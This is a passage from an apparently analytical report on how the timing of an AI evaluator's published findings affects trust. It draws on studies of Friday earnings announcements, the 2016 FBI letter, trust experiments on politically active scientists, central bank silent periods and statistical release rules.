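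Companies have long had a reputation for releasing bad news on Fridays, and quarterly earnings announcements provide much larger samples than drug alerts. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, studied 143,583 announcements from 1995 to mid-2006, 8,166 of them on Fridays. They measured how far each result differed from analysts' forecasts and compared how share prices moved after the best and worst surprises. The immediate price response was 15% smaller on Fridays, and the delayed response was 70% larger. About 60% of the total response to a Friday announcement came late, compared with 40% on other days. Trading volume was also 8% lower on Fridays.

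The difference may come from the companies rather than the day. Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, describes a test with Michaely and Rubin that covered earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share buybacks and new share issues. They separated companies that had announced on a Friday at least once from those that never had. Investors reacted less to the first group even when it announced between Monday and Thursday. Within that group, they reacted no differently on Fridays than on other days. If something similar is true of drug companies, moving a Friday alert to another day would save fewer lives than Diestre and colleagues estimate.

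Researchers disagree on how much of the Friday effect remains after this correction. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, say that in the US it remains for earnings announcements but disappears for others. They found no Friday effect in Australia and attribute this to the country's continuous disclosure system. This modestly supports release on completion, because a duty to publish promptly leaves companies less room to choose a quiet day.

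Changes that companies did not choose provide better evidence. *The five-day workweek system and investor inattention* (2017) examines the South Korean financial sector's move to a five-day week in 2002. Under the old six-day week, investors' immediate response to Friday news was stronger and their delayed response was weaker. This pattern reversed after the change.

In *Calendar rotations*, Noh, So and Verdi (2021) used the fact that months begin on different days of the week, which slightly shifts the dates when companies announce quarterly results, for reasons unrelated to the results themselves. They found that announcements that moved earlier received more attention from the media and investors. The sample covered 19,252 quarterly results from 2004 to 2017, according to MIT Sloan. Timing therefore affects attention, even if announcing on a Friday does not always make a difference.

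Companies may also try to hide bad news on days when people are paying attention. *Ed deHaan* (Simmons, 2014) describes a study of more than 120,000 earnings announcements from 2000 to 2011. DeHaan, Shevlin and Thornock measured attention using news articles, downloads of company filings, Google searches and the time analysts took to update their forecasts. Attention fell outside trading hours and on days when many companies reported, but not on Fridays. Companies released worse results at all three times. DeHaan points out that moving an announcement costs little, so managers may do it even if they only suspect that it works.

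DeHaan also says that nobody can know a company's intention in a particular case. Companies often change their dates for innocent reasons, which makes the strategic changes hard to spot. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) come closer to showing motive in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*. They found that the worst earnings news came out on Friday evenings, and that insiders then traded in the direction of the news.

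Johnson and So found in *Time Will Tell* that companies that scheduled their earnings later than expected went on to report worse news. Investors could see the schedule weeks ahead, but share prices did not reflect the bad news it signalled until the results came out. This is evidence against the assumption in models of disclosure that the audience draws the right conclusion from a late date. Investors failed to do so even with their own money at stake, and legislators or voters may well do no better. The finding also suggests that a fixed release calendar offers little protection if the evaluator can set the dates after seeing the results.

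All these studies measure the reaction to one announcement at a time. Share prices cannot show whether readers who noticed that an evaluator had picked a convenient release date would trust its later reports less.

### Scandals and share offerings

Gratton and colleagues tested their bombshell model, in which people with unsound findings tend to publish later, on two sets of data. The first came from Nyhan's list of scandals that appeared in the *Washington Post*, limited to the first terms of the five presidents from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush. They classed a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed wrongdoing or other damaging conduct by the president or people close to the president, and as fake if a libel case succeeded or all the politicians involved were eventually cleared.

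This left only 15 scandals. Over the whole term, the fake ones tended to appear later, but the evidence was weak. If real and fake scandals had followed the same timetable, chance would have produced a difference at least this large about 11% of the time (p = 0.114). The difference was much clearer in the last 60 weeks before the election (p = 0.003), but that result is based on ten scandals.

Even a clear difference would not show that anyone held a fake scandal back. Nyhan argues that a scandal needs both journalists and the opposition party to promote it, and that voters hostile to a president care less about the evidence. If parties become more eager to promote weak allegations as an election approaches, fake scandals would cluster before elections even if nobody delayed them.

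The second set of data covers US companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 2016. Investors can examine a company between the day it announces the sale and the day its shares start trading. Gratton and colleagues expected companies with worse prospects to leave less time between the two. They judged each company's prospects by whether its shares later did better or worse than the market.

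The data fitted this prediction for 403 offerings that the researchers judged after five years. For 529 that they judged after three years, the gaps of good and bad companies differed, but not in the exact pattern in the model. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether weaker companies chose short gaps strategically, since some may have needed the money sooner.

### The FBI letter of October 2016

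On 28 October 2016, 11 days before the US presidential election, FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress that the bureau had found more emails that might bear on its investigation of Hillary Clinton's private email server. The letter contained no finding about the emails, and Gratton and colleagues quote Comey's statement that the FBI "cannot yet assess" whether the material was significant. Among the options open to an AI evaluator, this was closer to releasing a finding early than to releasing it when the work is complete. Holden notes that nothing came of the reopened investigation.

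The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, customarily avoids public steps in an investigation shortly before an election if they could affect the result. Officials often call this unwritten practice the 60-day rule. In a June 2018 report, Michael Horowitz, the department's inspector general, found no evidence that political preferences had influenced Comey's decision to send the letter, but called the decision a serious error of judgement. Comey had described a choice between speaking and concealing, but Horowitz wrote that the choice was between following the department's practice and departing from it.

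Horowitz also found that the FBI had known almost all the relevant facts by the end of September, and he rejected its explanations for the delay. Once agents began to read the emails, they finished by 6 November. If they had started a month earlier, the FBI could probably have settled the matter well before the election. A rule of silence before elections works much better if the organisation does not let delays push its work into the silent period.

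Analysts disagree about how many votes the letter changed. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that it "very probably" put Donald Trump in the White House. In 2017 Nate Silver of the poll analysis site FiveThirtyEight calculated that Clinton's national lead fell by about three points in the week after the letter. Clinton lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each, so even a much smaller effect could have decided the election.

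A committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research reached a more cautious conclusion in the same year. It noted that Clinton's support had begun to fall a few days before the letter and had partly recovered by polling day. Other news was also affecting opinion in those weeks, and nobody can observe how the election would have gone without the letter.

Comey expected Clinton to win and feared that people would see her presidency as illegitimate if he stayed silent and they learned about the emails only after the election. The vote estimates do not help to judge this fear, because they measure the letter's effect on support for Clinton rather than whether the FBI lost more trust by sending it than it would have lost if the public had later discovered its silence.

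## Experiments and surveys on trust in experts who enter politics

Comey could only guess how the public would react to a letter or to silence, but researchers can measure such reactions more directly. They tell some people about an expert's political act and others about something neutral, then compare how much the two groups trust the expert. Most of these experiments are about scientists and scientific journals, so applying their results to AI evaluators takes some care.

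### Journals that endorsed a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) showed a summary of the endorsement to half of a sample of 4,260 American adults. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then compared the answers of the 3,885 participants who supported Trump or Biden.

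Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* as much less well informed than those who read about the design did, by 0.85 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary from person to person.) Their rating of the journal's impartiality was also lower, by 0.63. Biden supporters who read about the endorsement rated the journal 0.11 higher for being informed, but their rating of its impartiality barely changed. Without the endorsement message, Trump supporters rated the journal only 0.39 standard deviations below Biden supporters for being informed, so a single message more than tripled the gap.

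The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The study took place in the summer of 2021, when the Delta variant was spreading and the information could have affected their health.

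*Nature* seems to have gained little from the endorsement, since the message hardly changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump. But participants read it about nine months after the election, when few were likely to change their minds. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm an endorsement does than of what it might achieve during a campaign.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were sure it had made one. People may forgive behaviour they expect, which would be a reason for an evaluator to announce its publication rules early. But people who already expected *Nature* to support Biden may instead have lost trust in it before the experiment began.

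Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed Zhang's data and confirmed the loss of trust in the journal. They found weaker evidence for Zhang's result that the endorsement also reduced Trump supporters' trust in US scientists generally. Zhang had estimated that reduction at 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, much smaller than the loss of trust in the journal.

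Later experiments suggest that a scientific journal's endorsement of a presidential candidate reduces trust in science as a whole. In *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science*, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 6,281 participants, using endorsements from the 2020 and 2024 elections. Participants read a neutral description of a journal, either alone or with excerpts from its endorsement. Moderates and conservatives accounted for most of the fall in trust. Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, reports that liberals' responses were small and not statistically significant. The result for moderates matters to an AI evaluator because undecided legislators, and the voters they worry about, are often moderates.

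This evidence doesn't show how long the loss of trust lasts. Zhang questioned people once, immediately after they read the message, and notes that the effect might fade.

Pielke thinks that an institution has more to lose from partisanship than an individual scientist does, because its authority depends on serving everyone. In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile defence system known as "Star Wars". Frank Press, who was president of the US National Academy of Sciences at the time, told Pielke in 2006 that the academy never studied the proposal because about 60% of its members had signed a petition against it. Press believed that politicians would dismiss any report, even one by a balanced committee. This is one person's recollection two decades later, but it suggests that an evaluator could lose its usefulness on a bill because its staff had signed a petition about it, regardless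 of what the evaluator published or when.

### Scientists who back a policy

An evaluator is more likely to support a bill than to support a candidate, and experiments on advocacy for policies have found much smaller effects. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* gives the sample size as 1,235. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the posts as ranging from a report that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to a recommendation of a specific policy, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants.

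Wilson's credibility fell noticeably only when he argued for building more nuclear power stations, not when he called for action on climate change or even when he argued for the limits on coal plants. In *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, published in The Conversation, one of Kotcher's co-authors advises more caution when scientists promote specific, unpopular policies. Conservatives rated Wilson lower than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything.

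The study that found "no noticeable fall" could easily have missed a small one. If the six groups were of equal size, each had about 206 people, and a comparison between two of them had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. Zhang's result for informedness, averaged over Trump and Biden supporters, is a fall of about that size (0.27). A serious loss of trust on one side can look modest in the average, so an evaluator that tracks only its overall reputation might miss it.

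The effect of advocacy on a scientist's credibility also depends on the subject. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) asked 2,453 American adults about a scientist who discussed flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. The scientist gave only information, backed an uncontroversial solution or backed a controversial one. According to their 2019 *Correction*, backing a controversial solution lowered the scientist's credibility on flu (an estimated change of −0.38), raised it on severe weather (+0.26) and left it almost unchanged on climate change (−0.01).

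These differences partly reflected the motives participants attributed to the scientist. The two most important were serving the public and persuading it. This is awkward for an evaluator because readers can see either motive in the same report, and releasing it three days before a vote may make them more likely to suspect persuasion.

Many Americans already doubt experts' motives. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which only 23% of US adults believed that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

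Researchers disagree about whether more confrontational activism damages scientists' credibility. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, described climate protests to 2,856 Americans and found that a scientist did not lose credibility by taking part. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, object that this experiment compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who only endorsed it, rather than one who stayed out of activism.

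Thürmer and colleagues made that comparison in two experiments. In the first, 491 Americans rated a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures and spoke to the media, but no less persuasive. In the second, 636 people gave lower ratings to a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience and also trusted that scientist's field less. Thürmer and colleagues describe these negative effects as small but reliable. Their objection to the earlier experiment is good, so activism probably does reduce a scientist's credibility, though by far less than *Nature* lost among Trump supporters.

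### Political posts and unwelcome research

Scientists can also reveal their politics without formally endorsing anyone. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 US academics from 2016 to 2022. They found 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of ordinary US users.

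Alabrese and colleagues showed 1,704 Americans five invented scientists, each with a short Twitter biography and a real post that signalled either a political position or none. Participants rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table shows how the other scientists' ratings differed from those of the politically neutral scientist.

| Scientist's apparent politics | All participants | Democratic participants | Republican participants |
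|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

The pattern held in a second sample of 2,000 people. On average, the neutral scientist did best and participants penalized stronger views more, but they mostly penalized scientists from the other party. Democrats did not penalize a Democratic scientist, and Republicans slightly preferred a moderate Republican to a neutral scientist. The very large penalty for the strongly Republican scientist may partly reflect the post that Alabrese and colleagues chose, since other Republican posts might have annoyed people less.

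Journalists reacted similarly, which matters because most people hear about an evaluator's report from the news. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 135 journalists, 62% of them liberal. The journalists rated a strongly Republican scientist 33% less credible than a neutral one and were 40% less willing to feature an opinion piece by that scientist. They rated a strongly Democratic scientist only 5% lower than the neutral one, a difference that could be due to chance. An evaluator that seems to have taken a side might therefore lose coverage in the outlets that reach people beyond that side.

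The most useful test for evaluators came at the end of the main experiment, when participants saw a profile of an economist. In one version, the economist posted about economic theory. In the other, the economist posted about new research showing that certain policies had harmed migrants' health, but gave no sign of personal politics. Republicans rated the economist 12% less credible in the second version than in the first, while Democrats rated the economist 8.6% more credible. Adding "advocate for equality" to the economist's biography lowered credibility among Republicans by another 5%. Adding "proud patriot" instead raised it by about 5%.

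So a source can lose trust just by publishing a result that one side dislikes. In this case the research accounted for more of the loss among Republicans than the political label did. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two economists worked on different subjects. Some Republicans may have objected to any research on immigration, so the measured loss might have been smaller if the control group had read about a study of migrants with a more welcome result.

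People may guess an expert's politics from which risks the expert discusses. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* tests whether scientists seem more conservative when they discuss the dangers of marijuana and more liberal when they discuss those of climate change. If people read AI warnings the same way, an evaluator could gain a political reputation without mentioning a party or a bill.

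Experts may overestimate how much sharing their political views will damage their reputation. Alabrese and colleagues told 128 scientists how much the public trusted scientists who did not share political views on social media, and asked them to predict the figure for those who did. The scientists expected trust to be 30% lower, but the measured loss was 16.6%. An evaluator that withholds a finding to protect its credibility may also be overestimating the damage from releasing it.

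### What people say they want from scientists

Survey results are more favorable to experts in politics. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Most people (83%) agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science. Smaller shares disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies (23%), be more involved in policymaking (21%) or communicate their findings to politicians (19%).

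About a quarter of people chose the middle of the scale, so those low figures do not mean that everyone else was in favour. Thürmer and colleagues put global support for scientists' advocacy at 54%. They cite a US survey in which 51% of people wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates (67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans). Cologna and colleagues similarly found that people on the right, and conservatives, were less supportive of scientists' involvement. Their survey was online almost everywhere and probably over-represented educated people in some countries.

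These answers are still somewhat encouraging for an evaluator, because slightly fewer people objected to scientists telling politicians about their findings than to scientists campaigning for a policy. The survey also gives no evidence that most people want experts to keep their findings away from politics.

### Why the surveys and experiments differ

A person can want scientists to help make policy and still lose trust in a journal that endorses a candidate they oppose. Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists in general, without naming a policy, a field of research or a party, so respondents may well have imagined a scientist who agreed with them. In the experiments, participants judged a particular act, and many of them opposed the side it helped.

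The acts also differ in how much they reveal about the source. Zhang draws on Simon Donner's scale of scientists' public statements. Statements higher on the scale contain more of the scientist's own values and are more likely to alienate people who disagree. An endorsement is near the top because it tells voters whom to choose. Support for a policy is lower because people in both parties can favour it. A published finding is lower still if the source only describes what it tested and what happened, although the economist experiment shows that readers may object to that too.

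Hyde argues in *Science Shouldn't Be Political* that scientists should stay out of politics except in rare cases, because involvement reduces their credibility even when their work remains objective. The evidence supports this advice for endorsements. The advice is too broad if it also covers policy advocacy, where Kotcher and colleagues found little damage to credibility and Beall and colleagues sometimes found a gain. If it also meant withholding politically inconvenient findings, evaluators could do very little of their job.

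Nearly all of the experiments took place in the United States, where attitudes to scientists differ by party. Cologna and colleagues found no credible evidence in 41 of the countries they surveyed that being on the left or right was related to trust in scientists. An evaluator in one of those countries might lose less trust by releasing a finding that helps one party. The same could be true in the United States if voters divide less sharply over an AI bill than they did over Trump and Biden.

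An evaluator that publishes an unfavourable finding three weeks before a vote could lose the trust of the bill's opponents for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. They may trust the evaluator less because they dislike the finding. The economist experiment suggests that this happens, but waiting would probably only postpone it, since they may dislike the finding just as much a month later. They may also trust the evaluator less because the date makes them suspect that it wanted to influence the vote. Waiting could prevent only this second loss of trust, which none of the experiments above measured, because none varied the date of a finding.

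### How to test the effect of a release date

An experiment could measure the second loss by giving everyone the same unfavourable finding about an AI model and the same description of a bill on AI testing. Researchers would first ask participants whether they supported the bill, then assign each of them at random to one of five versions of the story:

- The evaluator published four months before the vote.
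- It published three days before the vote and gave no reason for the date.
- It published three days before the vote, under a rule it had announced a year earlier that it releases every finding on completion.
- It published the day after the vote and gave no reason for the date.
- It published the day after the vote, and a journalist then discovered that the report had been ready for three weeks.

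Comparing the first two versions would show how much a late release reduces trust, and comparing the second and third would show whether a public rule limits that loss. The last two would show how people react when they learn that the evaluator withheld a finding. An evaluator deciding what to do would probably care most about the comparison between the third and fifth, which would show the likely consequences of following a rule and of breaking one.

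Participants should rate the finding and the evaluator separately, because someone may accept a result and still resent its timing. Researchers could also copy Zhang's behavioural test by offering participants the evaluator's next report, and survey them again a month later to see whether any loss of trust lasted. Half of the participants could read about a reassuring finding instead, to test whether opponents of the bill object to late releases only when the news is bad for their side.

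Such an experiment would need about 700 people in each group, or 3,500 for the five versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. It would need about 7,000 to look separately at supporters and opponents of the bill, and double that to include the reassuring finding as well.

Even then, the experiment might exaggerate the effect of a date, because it would show the date to every participant. Johnson and So found that investors overlooked a warning sign in the scheduling of company results. Many people who read about an AI evaluation may likewise not know that a vote is due that week. Journalists and the bill's opponents are more likely to notice and tell them, so some participants should also read a critic's complaint about the timing.

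## Central banks, statistical offices and fiscal watchdogs

The experiments on trust did not vary when a finding was released, but some public bodies have for decades followed rules about when to comment or publish. Many central banks stop commenting on the economy before they set interest rates. Statistical offices publish on dates they announced months earlier, and in Australia and New Zealand officials must publish a fiscal forecast in the weeks before an election. The history of these rules gives some idea of how often people break them and whether the rules protect public bodies from accusations of political timing.

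### Silence before interest-rate decisions

A central bank's committee sets interest rates at scheduled meetings, and investors try to predict the result. Many central banks therefore have a silent period (also called a quiet period, blackout or purdah), when officials do not comment on matters that bear on the decision. The trade publication Central Banking surveyed 32 central banks in 2021 and found that half had one. The periods lasted 2 to 21 days, with an average of 10.

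The Federal Reserve's *FOMC Policy on External Communications of Committee Participants* (2026) bars members of the rate-setting committee from discussing the economy or monetary policy with the public from the second Saturday before a meeting until the end of the day after it. For the December 2026 meeting, this period runs from 28 November to 10 December. The European Central Bank's *Guiding principles for external communication for high-level officials* set a silent period of seven days before a meeting, and members who break the silence must report it to their own institution. Under the Bank of England's *MPC external communications code*, silence starts when the committee begins its deliberations, usually eight or nine days before the announcement, and ends when the Bank publishes its decision.

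The Bank of England wants to prevent "undue public speculation or market volatility", and the ECB's *What is the quiet period?* (2016) gives the same reason. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) adds that silence helps the committee to deliberate. A member who has just argued for a rate rise on television may find it awkward to change position two days later. In 2017 the Fed lengthened its silent period from seven days to ten, largely because members receive draft policy options ten days before a meeting.

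The reasons officials stay silent before a decision don't transfer easily to AI evaluators. Those officials make the decision themselves and could reveal it early. An evaluator doesn't vote on a bill and has no inside knowledge of how the vote will go.

The Fed's rules also distinguish opinions from routine publications. During a blackout, staff can still release regular data, surveys and model results and answer technical questions about them. If a release involves staff judgement, the Fed's chair or the president of a regional Reserve Bank must approve it in writing. An AI evaluator could publish its test results before a vote and decline to comment on the bill. But many AI findings, especially expert risk assessments, involve judgement. Somebody would have to decide which ones to publish, and critics would question that person's motives.

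The Fed's restrictions on trading and betting would be easier to copy. Under the policy, employees who know the committee's most restricted information should not order trades in shares or bonds during the blackout, and nobody with access to confidential committee information should bet on its decisions. An evaluator with an unpublished finding about a company preparing a share sale could adopt the same restrictions without keeping anything from the public.

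A silent period also needs a known decision to follow it. Cloud Y (2026), in *The Curious Case of the Vanished FOMC Blackout Schedule*, reports that the Fed's blackout calendar disappeared from its website in November, around the time the Fed announced that its October 2027 meeting would discuss strategy and not vote on rates. The blackout policy still applies to every regularly scheduled meeting. But the usual reason for silence is weaker when there is no rate decision to speculate about, and Cloud Y wonders whether the Fed will keep a blackout for the October 2027 meeting. Evaluators would often face this kind of uncertainty before legislative votes.

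### Breaches of the silence

Silent periods exist because officials' words seem to have more effect just before a decision. *Purdah* (Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2009) found that short-term interest rates reacted three to four times more strongly to Fed officials' statements shortly before meetings than to their statements at other times. Market volatility also rose. Some of the difference may come from what officials said, since those who speak at such a sensitive time may have something unusual to say.

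The study supports silence only if the extra reaction is harmful. Investors who trade on a stray remark may have to reverse their trades a week later, but legislators who pay more attention to a sound safety evaluation because a vote is near are using it as they should.

The best evidence on compliance comes from the ECB, whose communications staff have recorded members' public statements during silent periods since 2008. Rieder and Gnan (2021), in *The (Not So) Quiet Period*, obtained these confidential records for 131 periods up to December 2021. ECB staff had classed 134 of the 991 statements (about 14%) as breaches, or roughly one per silent period. Members see a summary of everyone's statements the day before the meeting, and colleagues may rebuke an offender informally, but there are no formal sanctions.

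Some breaches were probably accidents, since breaches were more common at the start of the silent period, when a member might not have noticed that it had begun, and in live interviews and press conferences than in written speeches. But members were also more likely to break the silence when inflation in their own country was far from the ECB's target. A one-standard-deviation increase in this gap, or in the gap between their country's long-term interest rates and Germany's, raised the probability that a statement was a breach by two to three percentage points, from an average of 13.5%. Members without a vote at the coming meeting were no more likely to break the silence than those with one.

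Markets reacted to breaches by members of the ECB's executive board and by governors from the five largest euro economies. One-month and three-month interest rates moved more than twice as much after these breaches as at randomly chosen moments in silent periods, and 50% to 80% as much as they did on average after the ECB's policy announcements. Breaches by governors from smaller countries had no clear effect.

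A silent period can increase the influence of whoever ignores it. If most AI evaluators agreed to publish nothing in the month before a vote, one that published anyway would face less competition for attention, and that evaluator might well be the least careful of them. Companies and campaign groups could still lobby during that month.

Rieder and Gnan also found that the number of times members declined to comment predicted whether the ECB would change its policy, while the number of breaches did not. Refusals were also more common before meetings at which members disagreed. Rieder and Gnan warn that these are only correlations, but an audience can learn from silence. If an evaluator that usually answers questions about its work suddenly refuses to say whether a report is finished, legislators may guess that the news is bad. The evaluator could avoid this by never discussing unpublished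 work, whatever the result.

### Leaks

Officials can also keep silent in public and talk to journalists or investors privately. *Informal Central Bank Communication* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) argues that the Fed has often done so. Part of the evidence comes from share prices. Between 1994 and 2011, US shares rose by an average of about 0.5% in the 24 hours before scheduled Fed announcements, when officials were supposed to be silent. *Stock Returns Over the FOMC Cycle* (Cieslak, Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2018) found that since 1994 investors had earned the whole equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, in even-numbered weeks counted from the last Fed meeting. The paper suggests that news of the Fed's thinking reached the market through informal contacts.

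The Fed's own papers are firmer evidence of a leak problem than the pattern in share prices, which might have another cause and can't show that a particular conversation took place. Vissing-Jorgensen found 114 documents from the Fed's rate-setting committee that discussed leaks. In a 2010 memo, Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, warned colleagues that leaks damaged the institution's credibility and made members less willing to exchange ideas freely.

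Vissing-Jorgensen explains why officials leak even though it harms all of them. Suppose two policymakers want different interest rates. Each can selectively reveal internal information to shift what investors expect. The central bank looks erratic if it then does something else, so whoever shifts expectations gains an advantage at the meeting. If the two disagree strongly enough, both leak, and their efforts cancel out. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which leaking is each policymaker's best choice but leaves both worse off than if neither had leaked, because the committee has less freedom to respond to new data.

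If an AI evaluator briefs legislators privately before a vote, a similar contest could follow, in which the bill's supporters leak the most alarming result and its opponents leak the caveats.

Leaked information also tends to be misleading. *Anonymous Eurosystem leaks* (Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder, 2023) examines 368 leaks about ECB policy between 2002 and 2021. In the 35 minutes around a leak, interest rates moved 60% to 95% more than normal, and 15% to 30% more than around public statements by named members. Named statements tended to bring market rates closer to the decision that followed, but leaks usually did not. Ehrmann and colleagues conclude that many leaks reflect minority views, and they advise investors to ignore most leaks.

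Fear of leaks can also lead officials to share less information. Vissing-Jorgensen cites reports that Mario Draghi, a former ECB president, circulated fewer policy papers before meetings because opponents might leak them, and that Fed staff left information out of their forecasts for a similar reason. An evaluator worried about leaks might likewise give legislators a vaguer briefing. Unless security requires a delay, publishing the full finding at the same time as the briefing would avoid both leaks and vague briefings.

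### Central banks during election campaigns

Interest-rate meetings sometimes fall just before elections. On 28 October 2026, six days before the US midterm elections, the Fed announced that it would keep its main rate at 3¾ to 4 percent. In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Fed chair Kevin Warsh calls inflation "too high", an unwelcome message for a governing party just before an election. But the meeting was on the Fed's regular calendar, and the Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* lists 17 to 29 October as the silent period around it. Readers therefore had much less reason to wonder about its date than about the date of METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, which appeared eight days later.

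The Bank of England restricts its communications during general election campaigns, in line with government guidance, but still issues its scheduled publications. In 2024, according to MNI's *BOE Cancels Appearances Until After Election*, Governor Andrew Bailey and other senior officials cancelled speeches, but the Bank planned to publish its committees' minutes and records, its routine data and any necessary statements about bank supervision.

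Even this limited silence has a drawback. In November 2019 two members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee unexpectedly voted for an immediate cut. BNN Bloomberg's *U.K. Election Stops BOE From Giving Markets Clues on Rate Policy* explains that the election on 12 December then made it harder for officials to prepare investors for a possible cut at the next decision, a week later. The committee left the rate unchanged, so the silence did little damage that time.

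### Release rules for official statistics

Unemployment and inflation figures can embarrass a government at any time, so statistical offices try to prevent anyone from choosing when to release them. In the United States, the main rules are in Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, which the White House budget office issued in 1985. Agencies must announce the year's release dates for the most important economic indicators in advance and publish the figures soon after compiling them. The president's economic advisers see the figures shortly before the public does, but officials outside the statistical agency can't comment until some time after the release.

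The waiting rule separates the numbers from the government's interpretation of them, and the ban on earlier comment is meant to give everyone the numbers at the same time. Donald Trump broke with the ban on 1 June 2018, when he wrote on Twitter, about an hour before the employment figures came out, that he was looking forward to them. He gave no numbers, but traders could correctly guess that they were good.

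The UK has gone further in limiting ministers' early access to statistics. A 2008 order generally capped it at 24 hours. In 2017 John Pullinger, then the National Statistician, ended routine early access to figures from the Office for National Statistics. Under the Bank of England's code, members of its rate-setting committee still sometimes see official statistics early, with the National Statistician's approval, but must not give outsiders any clue about them.

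Seeing figures early helps a minister even if the minister cannot change them. A day is long enough to prepare a rebuttal or schedule an announcement that will compete for coverage. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had a courtesy draft for a week. Companies have a better case for early access than ministers do, because they may spot factual mistakes or security problems that METR missed. An evaluator could give companies a short, fixed period to request corrections, and publish a list of who saw the draft and what changes they requested.

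Giving some people early access to a report can be serious even when it is accidental. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's fiscal watchdog, accidentally made its economic forecast accessible online shortly before the chancellor's budget speech, and journalists reported the contents before she began speaking. Richard Hughes, who chaired the watchdog, resigned a few days later, although nobody had shown that the forecast was wrong or that the early release was politically motivated.

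### The dismissal of the US labour statistics commissioner

A fixed release calendar did not protect the US Bureau of Labor Statistics from accusations of political manipulation. The bureau announces the dates of its employment reports long in advance. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump ordered the dismissal of Erika McEntarfer, the bureau's commissioner, and said that the figures were rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad.

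The bureau makes revisions like these because it publishes on time. Some employers reply to its survey late, so the first estimate is incomplete, and the bureau corrects it in the next two reports. Waiting for more replies could reduce revisions, but it would also delay the figures for employers, investors and the Fed. An AI evaluator that publishes preliminary results to meet a fixed date should expect similar suspicion when it changes them.

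Trump also accused the bureau of helping Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election, by overstating job growth before the vote and admitting the error afterwards. But the bureau announced its large preliminary correction, a reduction of 818,000 jobs, on 21 August 2024, eleven weeks before the election. Its last employment report before the election, published on 1 November, showed an increase of only 12,000 jobs, after hurricanes and a strike. A bureau trying to help Harris would probably not have published such a weak figure four days before the vote.

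William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. He said the commissioner does not see the figures until staff have finished preparing them, so McEntarfer had no opportunity to rig them. Keeping the commissioner out of the production of the numbers was at least as useful a defence as the release calendar.

The calendar therefore helped outsiders judge the accusation, but it did not deter the president from making it or protect the commissioner's job. The accusation was mainly about the content of the figures, and a release date cannot settle whether figures are right. The law gave the commissioner a four-year term, but the president ended it early. Similarly, an AI evaluator could lose a company's access or a funder's money after reporting bad news, and a calendar would not prevent that either.

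An agency also needs resources to keep to its release calendar. When the US government shut down in October 2025 because Congress had not approved funding, the bureau had to postpone its September employment report. The report appeared on 20 November, seven weeks late. The bureau had not chosen the delay, and outsiders could tell that the shutdown had caused it because they knew the original date.

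### Financial stability reports

Employment figures describe what has already happened. Financial stability reports are closer to an AI risk assessment, because in them central banks judge what could go wrong in the financial system and how bad it would be. Most central banks that issue these reports do so once or twice a year. They worry that a public warning might frighten people into causing the crisis it describes.

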